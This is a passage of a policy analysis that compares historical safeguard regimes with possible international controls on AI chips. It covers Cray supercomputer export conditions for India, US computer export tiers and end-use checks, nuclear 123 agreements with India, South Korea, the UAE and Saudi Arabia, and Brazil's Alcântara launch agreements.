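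The next dispute was over the model. India wanted Cray's XMP-24, which had two processors, but Washington would approve only the XMP-14, which had one. India accepted the smaller machine in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that the two governments signed one agreement for the $20 million sale and another with guidelines for later computer exports. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), an Indian minister told parliament that the larger model was "not considered releasable" but used identical processors. He added that the governments would consult regularly so that future exports kept pace with technology. India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) inaugurated the computer on 25 March 1989.

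*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says the machine was under "direct US security" until 1994 and that the United States had barred its use for space and nuclear research. This is hard to reconcile with the report that Washington had stopped insisting on American operators. Perhaps Cray's staff helped guard and maintain the machine while Indians ran the forecasts. Later US rules describe this division of labour in detail.

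The safeguards stopped at least one attempt at military use. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the weather centre had turned away Indian aeronautical engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The story comes from Stuart Auerbach's Washington Post article *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993), in which Cray's officials offer it as proof that their security worked. They had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and one refusal cannot show how many improper jobs got through. But this was an especially hard test of the safeguards, because the engineers worked on the host state's own weapons and the computer was in its own capital.

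Washington also seems to have relaxed the limit on the machine's size. In January 1997, Ahmed's *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* described the centre's computer as an XMP-216. The XMP-14 had one processor and four million words of memory, so an XMP-216 would have had two processors and sixteen million words, making it larger than the model India had originally been unable to buy.

A second sale, of a $10 million Cray to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, failed. Cray built the machine in about 1990, and US agencies then spent two years arguing about how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles. India withdrew in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer for the ageing technology and used the machine to test spare parts. Safeguards were probably harder to design for Bangalore than for New Delhi, because a research institute has many users and changing projects,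 while a weather centre runs much the same programs every day. The institute still got an American supercomputer in 1996, when Digital Equipment shipped one there, according to US officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998).

### How far the episode led to PARAM

India's government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build supercomputers at home. According to Business Standard, Gandhi asked in 1986–87 for a project on parallel processing, in which many small processors share one task. The American talks were then under way, and the sale had probably not yet been agreed. Washington had approved a Cray by the time C-DAC opened, and the long refusal in Bangalore came later. These dates complicate the account in C-DAC's *About Us*, shared by many Indian sources, that the centre was founded "in context of denial" of American machines.

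"Denial" is therefore too strong a word for what had happened by 1988, but India had good reason to feel dependent. It had waited two years for a smaller machine than it wanted, and its nuclear and space researchers could not use the machine. Several of the excluded groups built their own computers. Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science, lists five Indian parallel computers from this period, including one by the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and Flosolver, by the National Aerospace Laboratory.

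The American restrictions helped to create a supplier, C-DAC, whose machines carried no American conditions. C-DAC delivered its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work. India Environment Portal's *High tech competition* reports that the project cost 370 million rupees, compared with up to 300 million for a single advanced Cray, and counts about two dozen sales, four of them abroad. By 1993 C-DAC could link as many as 256 readily available processors and was selling PARAMs for $350,000. Auerbach reported that the latest one was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore, though far behind Cray's best. Two Russian research institutes were among the buyers.

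Opponents of the sale drew the opposite conclusion. Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, told Auerbach that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. His argument has some merit, since India devoted years and scarce engineers to building something it might have bought. Cray's representative replied that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American firms.

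Export controls probably brought the Indian programme forward and gave it political support, but cheap processors made it possible, and India might have tried parallel computing anyway. PARAM did not end India's dependence on American supercomputers. Cray and C-DAC were competing in 1997 to replace the weather centre's machine. The Lok Sabha's *Super Computer Deal* (2000) shows that members of India's lower house were asking in April 2000 about the late delivery of another American supercomputer for the weather agency.

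### What a safeguard plan required on site

The terms of the Indian agreement stayed secret, but the US government later published the conditions from which it chose. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the agency that later became BIS, lists 36 of them. After reviewing an application, the bureau told the exporter which ones the buyer had to accept in a signed safeguard plan. At their strictest they worked as follows:

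- The computer stood in one secure building with guards on duty at all hours. Security staff issued the passwords and changed them often, at unpredictable times.
- The same staff approved every user and kept a list of names and projects. A university also needed a panel of experts to review each request for computer time.
- Users could write and test programs freely, subject to inspection. Before a program could run with the machine's full resources, security staff and the manufacturer's representatives had to certify that it matched the licensed purpose.
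- Software logged all use. Staff checked the logs daily, kept them for at least a year and sent monthly reports. An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the user, carried out an audit every three months.
- US or company officials could inspect the site at short notice, at least once a year, and read programs and data as well as logs.
- Nobody could connect the computer to an outside network or a remote terminal without the bureau's permission.

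The manufacturer did all the maintenance and kept the spare parts locked away, and a breach could end the supply of parts. This gave more leverage than it would over a rack of modern chips, because a supercomputer of that period needed constant attention from its maker.

The importing government had to certify the plan. In effect, a ministry passed on the buyer's declaration that it would use the computer as agreed and follow the safeguards. The ministry also promised to tell the US government of any evidence of changes, such as a change of ownership, that could undermine the safeguards. The standard text did not commit the ministry to police the site or to keep the host's own military away from the computer, but the bureau could ask for further assurances case by case.

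The bureau later asked for this certificate less often. By the early 2000s about 90% of licences for the more sensitive countries used a standard plan, which most commercial buyers signed themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* reserved government certification mainly for military users, universities and particularly fast machines. In those cases the buyer had to submit its plan to its own ministry, which certified it and gave it directly to the US embassy. The American exporter could brief the ministry but could not handle the document, presumably to make forgery harder. The standard plan still required the logs, approved users and short-notice inspections, and according to the bureau's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* it also required two years of records.

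### Country tiers and rising thresholds

President Clinton announced a new system in October 1995, and the 1996 rule put it into effect. The system sorted countries into four tiers, much as the chip framework of January 2025 later sorted them into three. Western Europe, Japan and a few others in tier 1 could receive computers of any speed. Tier 2 included South Korea, Poland and most of Latin America. Tier 3 included India, China, Russia, Israel and the Gulf states, and had a lower threshold for military buyers (2,000 MTOPS) than for civilian ones. Tier 4 included countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran, and the bureau generally refused exports to them.

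The table gives the speeds, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed an individual licence. The figures from 1994 on come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 (before the tiers) | 195 (before the tiers) |
| 1994 | 1,500 (before the tiers) | 1,500 (before the tiers) |
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
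| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit, as tier 2 joined tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 |

The United States raised the tier 3 threshold five times in the two and a half years to January 2002, leaving it at almost a thousand times the 1991 figure. By 2004 a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1995 limits, buying one for an office in Delhi or even Seoul might have required an American licence.

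Officials raised the thresholds because faster machines had become common, though these machines could still have military uses. American engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, with a Cray of 958 MTOPS. The administration justified the 1999 increase by saying that computers up to 6,500 MTOPS were "uncontrollable" and that no clear line separated speeds with military uses from those without, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If so, a speed threshold could indicate how hard a computer was to obtain but not whether it was militarily useful.

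The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress now called the Government Accountability Office, questioned the basis for the 1995 changes. Its report *Export Controls* (1998) found that they relied on a Stanford University study that gave too little evidence that fast computers were uncontrollable and did not assess how countries of concern might use them. A companion report found that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers, which suggests that the controls still had some effect at the speeds where Washington was loosening them. The 2002 increase assumed that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widespread, but only one of ten companies GAO later surveyed had such a server, IT World Canada reported. Relying on forecasts may therefore free machines that nobody yet sells, although a government that waits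 for the market will obstruct ordinary trade.

A higher threshold also removed the safeguards that came with a licence. In one case, US officials had opposed the sale of an American supercomputer to a secret Israeli military site because they could not inspect it. Once the limit rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the machine no longer needed a security plan and the sale could go ahead, although nothing about the site had changed, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

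Limits were also hard to apply to clusters, because a buyer could link many small computers, each below the limit, and get the performance of a large one. C-DAC had in effect been doing this since 1991. Partly for this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS in American law with weighted teraflops in April 2006. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, had agreed on the formula the previous December. The new measure ranked modern designs better, but buyers could still connect machines after delivery.

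### Checks after shipment

Two cases from the 1990s show what could happen when nobody checked where exported computers went. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory after the United States had refused to license such exports. The US government wanted them back, but after two years of talks Russia only moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. In the other case, American officials found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute, which had bought it from a Hong Kong distributor without a licence. That computer was returned to the United States in November 1997.

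The same month, a new law in the defence act for the 1998 budget year took effect. Exporters had to give notice before sending a tier 3 country any computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and the sale needed a licence if any of four departments objected within ten days (Federal Register, 1998). The Commerce Department also had to verify every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country, whatever the buyer's business. The Clinton administration objected that visiting every site, including those already inspected, would be wasteful.

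The law also slowed changes to the thresholds. A new threshold for advance notice could take effect only six months after the president had justified it to Congress. The increase announced in July 1999 took effect on 1 February 2000, the same day the administration announced the next one. However, Congress had by then linked the inspection threshold to the notice threshold, so the two rose together.

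The inspection requirement depended on the cooperation of host governments, which Congress could not compel. China had allowed no checks before 1998, when it signed an agreement on visits to American high-technology exports. The agreement did not provide for unannounced visits, which the administration said no country would accept. In 1999, a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese resistance was still preventing the United States from confirming where computers were and who used them. The committee proposed lowering the speed limit on computers exported to China if Beijing did not cooperate with inspections.

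In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the Commerce official in charge of enforcement, testified that the backlog was about 700 inspections. By then, some of the computers awaiting inspection were too slow to be subject to export controls. More seriously, Garcia said, Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced computers with possible military uses. In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters on new terms for end-use visits, under which Chinese officials arrange the visits and accompany the Americans. These terms give inspectors a means of access, but they also give the host government advance warning and the power to delay visits.

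The safeguards in New Delhi were easier to carry out than the 1998 law. They covered one machine in a known building, with a narrow purpose and a manufacturer on hand, while the law required visits to hundreds of ordinary servers in countries with little interest in helping. The largest AI clusters are as easy to find as the Cray was, so officials could check a host's promise about the site even after a threshold like the 2026 draft's was out of date. Checking the users would be harder. The strictest plans of 1996 required permission for any remote terminal and approval of every program, and a cloud company that sells computing to thousands of customers over a network could not operate under such rules.

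## Nuclear cooperation agreements

The Commerce Department can license a chip export without an agreement with the buyer's government. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, however, an American company may sell a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel only to a country whose government has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that such a "123 agreement" sets the terms of trade but does not guarantee any trade. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still has to license each export.

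The law involves the government because civilian nuclear technology can also produce the explosive for a bomb. Most power reactors run on *enriched* uranium. An enrichment plant makes this fuel by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% to between 3% and 5%, and the same kind of plant can raise it to the 90% considered weapons grade. A running reactor also turns some of its fuel into plutonium, which a *reprocessing* plant can separate chemically. The decision to build a bomb would almost certainly be the state's, so a promise from the power company alone would be worth little.

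### What the host government promises

The act sets nine conditions for agreements with countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers. Several overlap, and the main promises are these:

- The host will not use anything it receives for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose.
- It will accept *comprehensive safeguards*, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, checks all the nuclear material in the country, whoever supplied it. Safeguards on the American items continue permanently.
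- It will protect the material physically.
- It will not pass the material to anyone else without American consent.
- It will not enrich or reprocess the material without American consent, and it needs approval to store plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
- If it explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the return of what it supplied, along with any plutonium made with it.

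The consent rights cover more than American fuel. If a host uses uranium from Kazakhstan in a reactor that contains American technology, it needs US permission to reprocess that fuel too. The foreign direct product rule extends American control over chips in much the same way.

Under comprehensive safeguards, inspectors mostly see the sites that a government has declared. After Iraq and North Korea exploited this, IAEA members drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. According to Kerr and Nikitin, 146 such protocols were in force by September 2026. American law does not require the protocol for a 123 agreement, but since 2020 presidents have had to justify to Congress any new agreement without one.

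### Congress and the export of know-how

The president sends each agreement to Congress with an assessment of the risk that it will help to spread nuclear weapons. Congress then has 90 days to review it, not counting long recesses. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president has exempted the country from a condition, the agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it.

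Congress can also allow an agreement to take effect but delay trade under it. It approved the first agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the president certified China's conduct, and it added further conditions after the Tiananmen Square killings. The agreement could not be used until March 1998. The 2018 export control act, under which BIS licenses chip exports, does not provide for comparable congressional review of large chip deals.

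Companies also export reactor designs, training and technical advice, often without a 123 agreement. The Secretary of Energy authorises these exports under rules known as Part 810, with the State Department's agreement. A general authorisation covers many activities in listed countries, most of which have 123 agreements. When a company applies for specific approval, the State Department normally obtains a written assurance from the recipient's government before the export can go ahead. The government promises to use the technology peacefully and not to retransfer it without American consent. This assurance is closer to what BIS wanted from host governments in its 2024 scheme for data centres than a full 123 agreement is.

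### Tarapur, where the supplier changed its law

General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, under an agreement that India and the United States signed in 1963. The United States agreed to sell India enriched uranium for the plant for thirty years, and India agreed to accept safeguards on the plant and use no other fuel there. The reactors began supplying power in 1969.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Tarapur played no part, but Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required comprehensive safeguards in countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states and applied the requirement to existing agreements after a transition period. India had accepted inspectors at Tarapur but refused to accept them at every nuclear site.

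In 1980 the NRC unanimously refused to license two fuel shipments to India's Tarapur plant, but President Carter overrode it. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate supported Carter by 48 to 46. Blocking them required both houses, so the fuel was sent. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, with the 1963 safeguards still in place. India also wanted to reprocess Tarapur's spent fuel, but the United States never gave the required approval, so the spent fuel piled up in storage.

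India argued that a domestic law could not change a promise between two governments, and it had a good case under international law. Under US law, however, a later act of Congress generally overrides an earlier agreement, and every shipment had always needed a licence. A host government can therefore have a valid promise and still not get its fuel. Chip buyers face a similar risk, since the remote access rule of November 2026 also put new conditions on equipment already installed.

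India bargained harder the next time. Its 2008 agreement includes American support for a fuel reserve in case supplies are interrupted. It also gives India advance consent to reprocess spent fuel, provided that India builds a new reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. American industry gained little from the agreement. No US company has sold India a reactor since, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons.

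### South Korea's wish to enrich and reprocess

South Korea is a treaty ally with the Additional Protocol in force, yet for years it has had to ask the United States for permission to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It imports its enriched uranium, and the storage pools at its power stations are filling with spent fuel. Its reactors derive largely from American designs, so the consent rights cover most of that fuel. American officials have worried about how granting permission would affect North Korea and other countries that might ask for the same, and they remember that South Korea had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s.

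The current agreement took effect in November 2015 and runs for twenty years. It allows South Korea to enrich uranium to below 20% if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees, so Seoul can request enrichment through a set procedure, subject to Washington's veto. At a summit in October 2025, President Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed on a wider role for South Korea in enrichment and reprocessing. Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026, as Park (2026) reported in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula defense*. By July the nuclear talks were moving much more slowly than expected, according to Yoo (2026) in a Korean column for Newspim.

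The Saudi agreement that month made the delay harder for South Korea to accept. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) complained that Washington was willing to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment while restraining an ally. The two countries' formal positions are closer than the editorial suggests, because both need a further American decision before they can enrich under their agreements. But South Korea's complaint is still reasonable, because Saudi Arabia has not accepted the Additional Protocol and may receive American enrichment technology, which the United States has never given to a country without nuclear weapons.

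American conditions on the technology also apply when South Korea exports it. A US official said in Seoul in October that the 123 agreement did not prevent South Korean companies from joining nuclear projects, and called the requirements on exported technology standard export control (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

### The Emirati bargain of 2009

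The UAE gave up the right to enrich or reprocess, which South Korea wants. Its agreement forbids both anywhere on its territory, whatever the origin of the material, and required it to bring the Additional Protocol into force before any American exports. If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States can end cooperation and demand its material and equipment back. A State Department spokesman later called these terms "the gold standard". Testimony to Congress in favour of the agreement, published by the Acronym Institute, described the UAE as having decided it could have nuclear power without making its own fuel.

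The UAE's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States entered into force on 17 December 2009. Ten days later, the UAE chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors that used American technology. The UAE had no nuclear power industry at the start of that year, so it could commit not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel without closing a working plant, and in return it quickly got the trade it wanted.

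The UAE also secured an equal-terms clause. President Obama's letter sending the agreement to Congress (American Presidency Project) says that the UAE's terms shall be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. The idea came from a 1981 American agreement with Egypt. If another state in the region gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement, but it does not get the better terms automatically.

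Washington hoped that others would follow, but in December 2013 the Obama administration decided not to demand the same renunciation from every country. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains only a statement in the preamble that Vietnam intends to buy its fuel abroad. The Saudi agreement is a much stronger test of the clause. American officials could argue that it does not yet permit any enrichment, so the UAE has nothing to match. That argument seems weak, because a conditional path to enrichment is better than a ban, and Saudi Arabia was also not required to adopt the Additional Protocol.

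### The Saudi agreement in December 2026

American and Saudi ministers signed their 123 agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. Earlier attempts had stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises American companies a share in a multi-billion-dollar programme under "the highest standards" of safety and nonproliferation.

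Before Saudi Arabia can enrich material covered by the agreement, the two governments must complete a two-year study of whether enrichment makes commercial sense and then agree in writing. The initial limit is 5% uranium-235, which could be raised to 20% after a second study. The Arms Control Association points out that enriching to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil to keep the centrifuge technology secret. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another partner after ten years if the study goes against such a plant. Two side letters that may settle these points remain secret.

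A separate safeguards agreement takes the place of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors can visit covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can take environmental samples, and Saudi Arabia must describe every building where joint work takes place. But the agreement covers only those sites. If inspectors suspected a hidden plant elsewhere, the two governments would consult the agency, but the text does not appear to oblige Saudi Arabia to admit the inspectors. Administration officials told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the special provisions more than make up for the missing protocol. That may be true for material that leaves a joint site, but the provisions offer much less protection against a secret programme, which is the greater worry because the crown prince has said that Saudi Arabia would match an Iranian bomb.

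The day after he announced the agreement, President Trump posted that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, which would mean recognising Israel. The agreement's text does not mention the accords. White House officials still maintain that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Because each export needs its own licence, a president could probably enforce such a condition without amending the agreement.

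The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block it, with three Republicans joining the Democrats (Zengerle, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). The agreement was then due to take effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026). The resolution's sponsors said they would return to the matter once the Democrats, who won both houses in November, took control. The Democrats could try to attach conditions to exports, as Congress did with China, though a veto would be hard to overcome.

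Supporters in the Senate argued that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China. The Arms Control Association replies that neither China nor Russia has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, despite existing nuclear ties, and that Russia prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor. The reply is persuasive about enrichment but less so about reactors, because Chinese and Russian companies are among the four that Saudi Arabia has asked to bid for its first two reactors.

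### How far the nuclear model fits chips

A 123 agreement relies on existing inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who do not work for the supplier. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. No international body inspects AI data centres, so a host that agreed to checks on its chips would usually have to admit American officials or auditors. Such access can be very unwelcome, as it was when India objected to American surprise inspections of its weather computer.

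IAEA inspectors can also weigh and sample nuclear material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Specks of dust can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Chips are, if anything, easier to count than uranium in a processing plant's pipes, but counting them cannot detect misuse, which shows up only in the operator's records.

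Even with good records, the inspectors would need an agreed definition of misuse. The NPT provides one for nuclear technology, because its members without nuclear weapons have all pledged not to acquire them, but no treaty defines which AI models are forbidden. American restrictions on customers follow American foreign policy, and a host that trades with China may see no reason to adopt them.

A thirty-year agreement suits a reactor, which can run for sixty years, but AI chips lose much of their value in a few years. Negotiations as long as those with Saudi Arabia would outlast several generations of chips. The right to demand equipment back would be a weak penalty once the equipment was four years old, and copies of a model trained on it could remain anywhere. Cutting off fuel would eventually have stopped the Tarapur plant, but installed chips would keep running after a supply cutoff until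 they failed.

Nuclear material also has to be shipped to reach another country, whereas users abroad can access chips remotely. A promise against retransfer would therefore have to cover computing services as well as the chips.

A supplier of advanced chips is harder to replace than a supplier of uranium. A state that loses its nuclear supplier can look for ore and build centrifuges, as Pakistan did, but hardly any state can build a factory for advanced chips. As long as that remains true, the United States can demand a great deal from chip buyers, with or without a treaty.

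### Proposals to copy it

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI. *Governance of superintelligence* (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, 2023) suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects, with authority to inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power. It added that tracking computing and energy use could help. The plan concerns AI developers more than the countries that host chips, though inspectors would have to enter the buildings that house the chips.

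In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who works on AI policy, draws on another part of the nuclear model. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and coordinate to stop outsiders from undermining the rules. This resembles a 123 agreement, in which the host accepts limits in return for access. Sharing benefits would give host governments a better reason to cooperate than the threat of refusal alone.

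The sharpest objection to restricting access comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nonproliferation is a poor model because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They add that concentrating AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, and they would rather prepare society to withstand misuse. Their objection is strong against any attempt to keep a given level of AI ability out of reach for long, but weaker against rules for the very largest clusters, which remain expensive, few and easy to find.

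There is a separate dispute over whether anyone could verify such rules. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes from the nuclear record that the difficulties could be reduced to a level that arms control has managed before. That would take substantial preparation, above all developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments could negotiate framework agreements with chip hosts long before these methods are ready, but until then they would rely mostly on the operator's own records.

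## Space launch agreements and the dispute over Alcântara in Brazil

The United States signs a *technology safeguards agreement* with a country that wants to launch American rockets or satellites from its soil. Whereas nuclear agreements bring outside inspectors into the host's buildings, this kind of agreement keeps the host's own people out of some of them. People approved by the US government control access to the hardware from the day it arrives until it is launched or sent back. This is meant to stop the host from learning how the hardware works, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can be modified to carry a warhead.

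The agreement has no size threshold, so a single American component can bring a launch under it, even if the rocket comes from another country. *The Discussion in the Brazilian National Congress of the Brazil-USA Agreement* (Monserrat Filho and Leister, 2001) estimated that US law controlled about 80% of international launches, so a launch site without an agreement could serve few customers.

### How Brazil came to ask for an agreement

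By the late 1990s Brazil had spent nearly $300 million on its space centre at Alcântara, on the northern coast. The site is just over two degrees south of the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives an eastbound rocket extra speed and saves fuel. In April 1998 the state company marketing the site signed a memorandum with Italy's Fiat Avio and two Ukrainian firms to launch a Ukrainian rocket, as Monserrat Filho and Leister recount in *Brazil-USA Agreement on Alcantara Launching Center* (2000). Fiat Avio invited the American company Motorola to take part with its satellites, and Motorola consulted the US government, as the law required. The US government sent Italy an informal diplomatic note advising against the deal, and the Italians and Ukrainians lost interest.

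Brazil then proposed a safeguards agreement. American officials would at first negotiate only if Brazil gave up its own satellite rocket, the VLS, which they thought could have military uses. Brazil refused. Since 1995 it had belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that restrict missile exports. Under a compromise, Brazil kept the VLS but promised not to spend income from American launches on it. One US diplomat said that Brazil had the right to build the rocket, but "the US has the right to contribute nothing to it". The two governments signed the agreement on 18 April 2000.

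### The clauses that caused offence

Brazil's Congress had to approve the agreement. In August 2001 Waldir Pires, the deputy who reported on it to the lower house's foreign relations committee, recommended rejecting it. He objected that nearly all the obligations fell on Brazil. Ronaldo Sardenberg, the science minister who had signed it, replied that "the asymmetry is not in the Agreement, but in the international reality".

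The restricted areas drew much of the criticism. The Portuguese text, Governo do Brasil's *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil e o Governo* (2000), required Brazil to set aside areas of the centre where only people authorised by the US government would control access, day and night. US officials could inspect these areas without notice and watch them by camera. The Brazilian government replied that each area would exist only for a particular launch and might be just part of a room if it held a sensor, or a shed if it held a rocket. It also counted at least ten points at which Brazil could stop a launch. Those were real safeguards, but the treaty itself set no maximum size or duration for the areas.

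The agreement also barred anyone from opening sealed American containers in Brazil. Brazil had to trust the list of contents that the United States would provide. Pires warned that Washington could use the site to launch spy satellites against Brazil's friends. The science ministry answered that Brazilian officials could verify the contents, and cited a clause on unloading. Pires had the better reading, because that clause only lets Brazilians help unload under American supervision.

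Pires argued that the real aim of the ban on spending launch income on the VLS rocket was to stop the rocket itself. His suspicion was reasonable, since American negotiators had begun by demanding its cancellation. But the ban would have been hard to enforce because, as Sardenberg pointed out, the money would go into the general budget. Brazil could in practice spend it on the rocket, though he said it would not.

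Other clauses limited Brazil's choice of partners. It could not launch for a country that either government judged to have repeatedly supported terrorism, which gave Washington a veto over some customers. It also could not accept significant equipment, staff or money from countries outside the MTCR unless both governments agreed. China, which was building satellites with Brazil, was outside the regime. The Brazilian government replied that China had never shown interest in launching from Alcântara. These limits had little to do with protecting American hardware and made it easier for opponents to present the whole agreement as an attack on sovereignty.

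Monserrat Filho and Leister saw no fundamental reason to reject the agreement, but Congress recommended changes in 2001, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. An opponent of the agreement wrote in Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, that the Workers' Party led the resistance with help from parties in the governing coalition, and that the agreement then stalled in the lower house's constitution and justice committee. Some accounts also credit a 2002 plebiscite, but it was organised by churches, unions and social movements and had no legal force.

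### What changed in 2019

Brazil's alternatives then failed. A VLS rocket exploded on the ground at Alcântara in 2003, killing 21 people, and Brazil later abandoned the VLS, which never reached orbit. A new partnership with Ukraine ended in 2015, also without a launch. Brazil signed a revised agreement with the United States in Washington on 18 March 2019, during a visit by President Jair Bolsonaro.

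Bojikian, Mariano and Thomaz (2022) compare the disputed clauses of the two treaties in *O Acordo de Alcântara e o desenvolvimentismo*. The table gives the main differences, with the 2019 terms taken from the Senado Federal's *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil e o Governo* (2019).

| Subject | 2000 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted areas | Brazil provides them and people authorised by Washington control access | Both governments designate them. Washington still decides who enters, but Brazilian police and firefighters may go in when their duties require it |
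| Badges for those areas | Only the US government, or companies it authorises, may issue them | The same issuers, after consulting Brazil. If Brazil objects to a person, the governments consult |
| US inspections | At any time, possibly without notice | The same |
| Sealed containers | Nobody may open them in Brazil | If Brazil asks, American staff open them in front of Brazilian officials, who may not photograph or technically examine the contents |
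| Launch income | Not for rockets or unmanned aircraft of any kind | Available for the space programme, but not for MTCR "Category I" systems |
| Launches for states accused of supporting terrorism | Banned if either government makes that judgement | The same, with consultations if one government has doubts |
| Inputs from outside the MTCR | Banned if significant, unless both governments agree | The same, presented as following from Brazil's own commitments |
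| Debris from a failed launch | Brazil returns it without studying or photographing it | The same, but the governments may agree exceptions, particularly for health, safety or the environment |

The container clause improved most for Brazil, because its officials could now see inside the containers. The income clause still bars Brazil from spending the income on most rockets able to reach orbit, because Category I covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, including space launchers. Brazil can spend the income on satellites or buildings.

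The new text gives Washington more freedom in one respect. Washington can suspend or revoke a licence if it concludes that a breach may have occurred, whereas the 2000 text required it to conclude that one had occurred. Brazil has the same looser standard for its own licences, but it has much less to withhold.

Brazilian officials described the terms too favourably. Under the treaty, most Brazilians need American authorisation to enter the restricted areas, but Marcos Pontes, the science minister, told deputies that Brazilians would have access to every part of the centre, according to Defesa Aérea & Naval's *Ministro Marcos Pontes garante soberania do país e controle do Centro*. The treaty requires Washington only to let its companies give Brazil information about radioactive or harmful materials, whereas the United States must ensure that Brazil receives it according to a Senate committee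 report in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 61ª Reunião* (2019). Brazil's right to object to American staff provides only for consultation, though the Wilson Center describes it as a veto.

### Approval and the communities near the base

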